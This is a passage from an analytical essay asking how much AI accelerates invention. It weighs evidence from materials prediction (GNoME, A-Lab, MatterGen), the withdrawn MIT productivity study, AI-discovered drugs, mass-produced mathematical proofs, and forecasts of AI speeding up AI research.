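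A-Lab is still good evidence that robots can speed up synthesis. It attempted 58 targets in 17 days. At that rate, one laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 of GNoME's stable crystals, and 300 laboratories would need about a year. The estimate is rough because A-Lab handled only powders that survive in air. The estimate also assumes that the software correctly identifies what the robots have made.

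Choosing better compounds to attempt would save more time than adding robots. Only 8 of the 34 compounds that Di Gianluca and colleagues attempted formed an ordered crystal of the intended composition, and chemists had already reported three of those. The team used arc melting, a quick method that doesn't suit every compound, so some of the compounds that failed to form might do so with another method.

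Di Gianluca and colleagues also describe earlier tests with very different results. One team made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single, well-understood chemical family, and another made none of 15. In their own data, 11 targets had a low predicted risk of disorder, a clear energy advantage and no calculated tendency to distort. Eight of those formed, and none of the other 23 did. They chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the pattern needs to be tested on new targets, but it suggests that quick filters could remove many bad candidates.

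### MatterGen and the search for new structures

Later programs have had similar trouble. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, generates crystals meant to have requested properties, such as resistance to compression. To demonstrate it, its developers chose a predicted oxide of tantalum and chromium, TaCr₂O₆, and reported making a disordered version. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this was essentially a compound chemists had reported in 1971, and that it was already in MatterGen's training data.

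The known oxide has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, whereas MatterGen's was meant to have twice as much chromium as tantalum. Juelsholt estimates from the published X-ray data that 43% of the sample's metal is tantalum, which is closer to the known compound than to the prediction. The exact figure is uncertain because the original report doesn't describe the instrument.

The dispute is also about what counts as new. Tantalum and chromium can mix in this structure over a continuous range of proportions, so anyone could "predict" endless unreported compositions. Juelsholt would accept a new composition as a discovery if it performed better, but MatterGen's oxide resists compression less than the known one does (169 versus 181 gigapascals). Juelsholt did not identify any other public MatterGen predictions as known compounds, except for some iron oxides that are probably also disordered.

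In *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could find a new *type* of structure. Schoop's group had discovered one by ordinary laboratory exploration, in a compound of gadolinium, nickel and tin. Neither MatterGen nor another program, DiffCSP++, reproduced it within the number of attempts allowed. This is only one case, and more attempts might have succeeded. Still, the structure consists of two known units stacked together, so Zhang and colleagues think a program able to reason about stacking could have derived it.

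### Whether a proposal is an invention

Proposing a candidate is part of inventing a material, and the less work it leaves for other people, the larger that part is. In the chemical family where 15 of 16 predictions succeeded, the proposal was a large part of the invention. GNoME's users get several hundred thousand formulas with no recipes and, for nearly all of them, no demonstrated use. Someone still has to choose a compound worth making, find a way to make it, check that the result matches the calculation and discover what it is good for. Cheetham told 404 Media that nobody has time to go through millions of possibilities, and Schoop said that scientists know the properties of only a fraction of the roughly 50,000 inorganic compounds already on record.

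So GNoME's 381,000 stable crystals are leads for inventors rather than inventions, though leads can still help. Aykol (2024), presenting for DeepMind, cited a study by Miura and colleagues in which GNoME's database made synthesizing new materials more efficient.

These shortcomings are weaker evidence against Good's claim than they may seem. Cheetham and Seshadri found most of them by reasoning about published entries, without making any samples. An ultraintelligent machine would know at least as much chemistry as they do and could have removed TbSmSeO₂ from the list. It would still need to know which compounds form at real temperatures, which existing calculations often get wrong. But the experiments needed to find out are short. Di Gianluca and colleagues melted each sample for a few minutes at most, and heated some for another week. For compounds like these, choosing what to make has limited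 progress more than waiting for results. Waiting may become the greater limit once a compound exists and someone has to show, for example, that a battery containing it will last for years.

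## How fast whole projects move: the withdrawn MIT study, drug trials and mathematics

AlphaFold and GNoME each speed up one step of research. To measure AI's effect on whole projects, someone would have to follow many projects, some with AI and some without, from first idea to finished product. From November 2024 to May 2025, many economists believed that a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had very nearly done this.

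### The study of 1,018 scientists

Aidan Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, described an AI tool that a large, unnamed American company had given to 1,018 of its scientists. The tool proposed recipes for materials with requested properties. Teams received it in three waves, in random order, so he could compare scientists who had the tool with those still waiting for it. He reported that the tool led scientists to discover 44% more materials, file 39% more patents and, some months later, produce 17% more product prototypes containing the new materials.

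The gain shrank between idea and prototype, as a sceptic would expect, but a good part of it remained. Toner-Rodgers concluded that the later stages of development had not fully held the discoveries back. Even taken at face value, the study followed discoveries only as far as prototypes, because reaching the market from there can take years or decades.

The random order made the study persuasive because it ruled out stronger teams having adopted the tool first. The results were also plausibly uneven. The top tenth of scientists discovered 81% more materials while the bottom third gained almost nothing, and 82% of the scientists were less happy in their work. In a November 2025 Wall Street Journal article, *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, Dugan and Lahart point out that the findings fitted neither the optimism of the MIT economist David Autor nor the pessimism of his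 colleague Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate. Both men praised the work. Within weeks, the study had featured in congressional testimony and in *Nature*.

### What MIT announced and what outsiders inferred

In January 2025 Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, wrote to Acemoglu and Autor with doubts. The software seemed too good for the date the company had supposedly introduced it, and he could not see why a company would keep such a success secret. The two professors took the matter to MIT's disciplinary committee.

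MIT published its conclusion on 16 May 2025 in *Assuring an accurate research record*. The university said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. It asked the preprint server to mark the paper as withdrawn. Acemoglu and Autor added that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion. MIT referred to misconduct and noted that the author had left, but privacy rules prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review. It has not said publicly whether the experiment took place.

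*AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a blog post by a writer trained in materials science, goes further. The blogger thinks Toner-Rodgers most likely invented the data, and lists signs that readers might have caught earlier. Hardly any American company employs that many people to discover materials, let alone materials as different as metal alloys and biomaterials. Nearly every test in the preprint gave a clear, statistically significant result. The preprint also used a single score to measure how new each material's structure was, which makes little sense across such different substances.

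Dugan and Lahart reach the same conclusion from other evidence. Corning and 3M, the two companies that Elkan thought might fit the description, denied running the experiment or sharing data. The number of research teams fell from 421 in a draft from April 2024 to 221 in one from September. Toner-Rodgers told fellow students that he had faked the agreement to use the company's data, but maintained that the data were real. Fabrication looks like the best explanation, but that is an inference.

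By then, writers were citing the study in arguments about how soon AI will transform science. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that focuses on risks from AI, cited it in March 2025 in the first version of *Will we have AGI by 2030?* as evidence that AI was already making top materials scientists much faster. The version updated in October 2026 leaves the study out, and a note explains why and quotes MIT. The correction hardly affects the article's case, which rests mainly on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores.

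The withdrawal removes one piece of evidence that AI speeds up industrial research. Anyone whom the study made more confident of a speed-up has reason to return to their earlier view, but it would be a mistake to cite the withdrawal as proof that AI doesn't help laboratories.

### What sound evidence from companies there is

Nobody has published a trustworthy replacement that follows projects from idea to prototype. The closest study, *AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026), is broader and less direct. It combines records of when American companies installed AI products with 791,040 patents that 2,600 listed companies filed between 2011 and 2021. Companies that adopted AI went on to file more patents than those that had not yet adopted it, and other inventors cited their patents more often. The rise came only after adoption, which makes it less likely that these companies were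 already pulling ahead.

Productivity at the adopters rose by about 9% relative to the non-adopters. Part of that gap arose because productivity fell at the non-adopters, which might have lost business to the adopters. After allowing for this, Acharya and colleagues estimate that adoption raised productivity across the companies by about 0.6% in a typical year.

This is useful evidence of a modest benefit, but it doesn't measure how much faster AI makes a project. Adopters spent more on research and hired more inventors, so some of the extra patents came from extra people, although output per inventor rose too. The companies chose whether to adopt AI, and statistical adjustment can't fully replace random assignment. The data end in 2021, before the systems that now write software and prove theorems.

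### Drugs: a faster start and the same long trials

A new drug usually goes through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. How long the trials take depends largely on how quickly patients' bodies change. If a disease gets worse over a year, researchers need about a year to see whether a drug has slowed it.

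Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has gone further in development than most drugs that AI helped find. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to pick the protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it, and had a candidate ready for preclinical testing in about 18 months. That work commonly takes companies two and a half to four years.

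Human testing began in late 2021. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 people, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but only 18 patients took that dose. Insilico Medicine announced that the first Phase 3 patient received the drug on 9 September 2026. The trial's lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well.

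That would put approval in 2029 or 2030, about eight years after the first human dose and ten or eleven years after the project began. AI may have saved one or two years at the start. If it had found the molecule instantly, it would have saved another 18 months. The human trials have so far taken about as long as trials usually do.

AI could help more by sending better drugs into trials, which would yield more medicines even if no trial got shorter. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) examined drugs from companies built around AI. Of the 24 that had completed Phase 1 by the end of 2023, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In Phase 2, four of ten succeeded, about the usual rate. Ten drugs are too few to show much, because four successes would not be surprising if the true success rate were anywhere from about 12% to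 74%.

The pattern still makes sense. A molecule can pass Phase 1 if it is safe and behaves as intended in the body, which chemists can partly design for. To pass Phase 2, it also has to act on a target that matters in the disease. Biologists often don't know whether a target matters, and this is true of many of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicted.

There is little evidence yet that Isomorphic Labs will cut drug discovery to months, as Hassabis hopes. In January 2025 he hoped to have the company's first drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. A year later he had moved the target to the end of 2026. This delay is in starting the trials, so it can't be explained by how long trials take.

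*Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, a 2026 essay on biomedical research, lists delays that have nothing to do with biology: grants that take 12 to 18 months to arrive, ethics approvals, contracts between universities, and slow patient recruitment. The essay also describes Capable, a San Francisco company that says it can go from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. To do this, the company built its own animal facility, got its protocols approved in advance and keeps veterinarians on standby.

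The essay uses Capable to show that laboratories, not AI, are the bottleneck. But the example also shows that people can remove some bottlenecks when it is worth the effort, and having many good drug candidates would make it more worthwhile. However, Capable's 24 hours cover only early tests on cells and mice. Nobody can find out in 24 hours whether a drug protects someone's lungs for a year. An ultraintelligent machine might simulate the answer, but regulators would probably want trials to check the simulation.

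AI seems to have shortened the search for some drugs and perhaps made them safer. There is no good evidence yet that it makes them more likely to work, or that it has shortened their trials.

### Mathematics: almost no waiting

Mathematicians can check a proof without waiting for a drug trial or a materials experiment. They can read it or use software such as Lean to verify every step. If physical bottlenecks hold AI back in other fields, mathematics should move much faster, and in 2026 it did.

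On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from across mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of them and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly one in eleven. Each result took about three hours of computing on average and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, which can sometimes be found by a clever search, and most of the rest were general proofs.

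Lean certificates accompanied 42% of the results. A certificate guarantees that the conclusion follows, but someone still has to check that the computer version of the problem means the same thing as the original. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), djbinder reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, on 20 November. Djbinder also ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the years 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

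Those figures imply a rate at least 60 times the earlier average, far beyond the tenfold speed-up needed to fit a century into a decade. That rate may not last, because these problems had piled up over decades and newly capable AI will solve the ones within its reach first. No one yet knows how fast AI can solve the next hundred, or how quickly anyone will pose new problems as good. But even if the rate fell a lot, mathematics would still move several times faster than before.

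The results are strong evidence for the premise that AI can do the intellectual work of invention, at least where a problem has a precise statement and a checkable answer. They also make it hard to argue that AI can only rearrange what is already known, though it does build on human work, much as human mathematicians borrow from one another. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that a favourite technique of his had turned up in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two very different problems.

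People wrote nearly all the mathematics the models learned from, and they made the problems famous by deciding which questions were worth asking. They may also want to understand the answers, which takes much longer than checking them.

Theorems are also a long way from products. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote in October that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One gives a faster method for computing the Fourier transform, which is used throughout signal processing, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical uses to follow once mathematicians have absorbed the new ideas. He adds that they could also leave that work to AI, if they are happy to let it do the understanding as well. If they insist on understanding the results themselves, human reading speed could become the next bottleneck.

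### AI research and the supply of computing power

Good's intelligence explosion depends above all on the design of better machines. AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments need no cells or patients, but researchers have to train and test models to find out which ideas work. This uses a great deal of computing power, which companies never have enough of.

AI already seems to be speeding this research up. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has made overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. (If the factor of two is split in proportion on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.)

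Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, stress that speeding up all progress by 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. Anthropic's staff estimate in surveys that AI speeds up their coding about fourfold, according to 80,000 Hours. If both figures are roughly right, more than half of the gain in coding speed does not turn into faster progress, as one would expect from the bottleneck argument.

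The group's forecast changed sharply as a result. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow things down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They reach these dates partly by extending recent trends, such as the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. They also kept only the runs of their existing model of AI progress that matched METR's estimate. In those runs, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which is the feedback loop Good described.

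The forecast depends heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3, and its estimate covers a single company. The forecasters have also changed their views quickly. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their forecasts only slightly. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. A surprise that large is a good reason to change one's mind, but it also shows that the model was missing something they have not identified.

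The group underestimated the speed of progress in one earlier forecast and overestimated it in another, a scenario published in 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had come at about 65% of the pace predicted in that scenario, a figure later revised to 75%.

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long argued for slower forecasts, expects full automation to take until about 2040. In a November 2026 debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He argued in a 2025 essay, which 80,000 Hours calls probably the most influential case against AGI arriving soon, that AI research needs computing power and data as well as ideas. If he is right, a million automated researchers would soon have to compete for the same chips.

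The queue may get longer, because growth in computing power could slow. The computing power available for AI now grows about threefold a year. 80,000 Hours warns that this could fall to around 50% a year from 2029, because only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it can expand only so fast. Progress that used to take two years might then take three to five. Customers earning trillions of dollars from AI would pay a great deal for more chips, which could ease this limit, but new factories and power stations would still take years to build.

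Much of the disagreement between Erdil and the AI Futures Project is about whether better thinking can make up for scarce computing power. Automated researchers could learn more from small models and find ways to train large ones with less computing power. The second would be especially valuable because it would allow more experiments on the same chips. METR's estimate suggests that scarce computing power has not stopped AI from speeding up research so far. But the estimated speedup, a factor of 1.7, is modest compared with the explosion Good described, and it comes from a period when the supply of chips was growing unusually fast.
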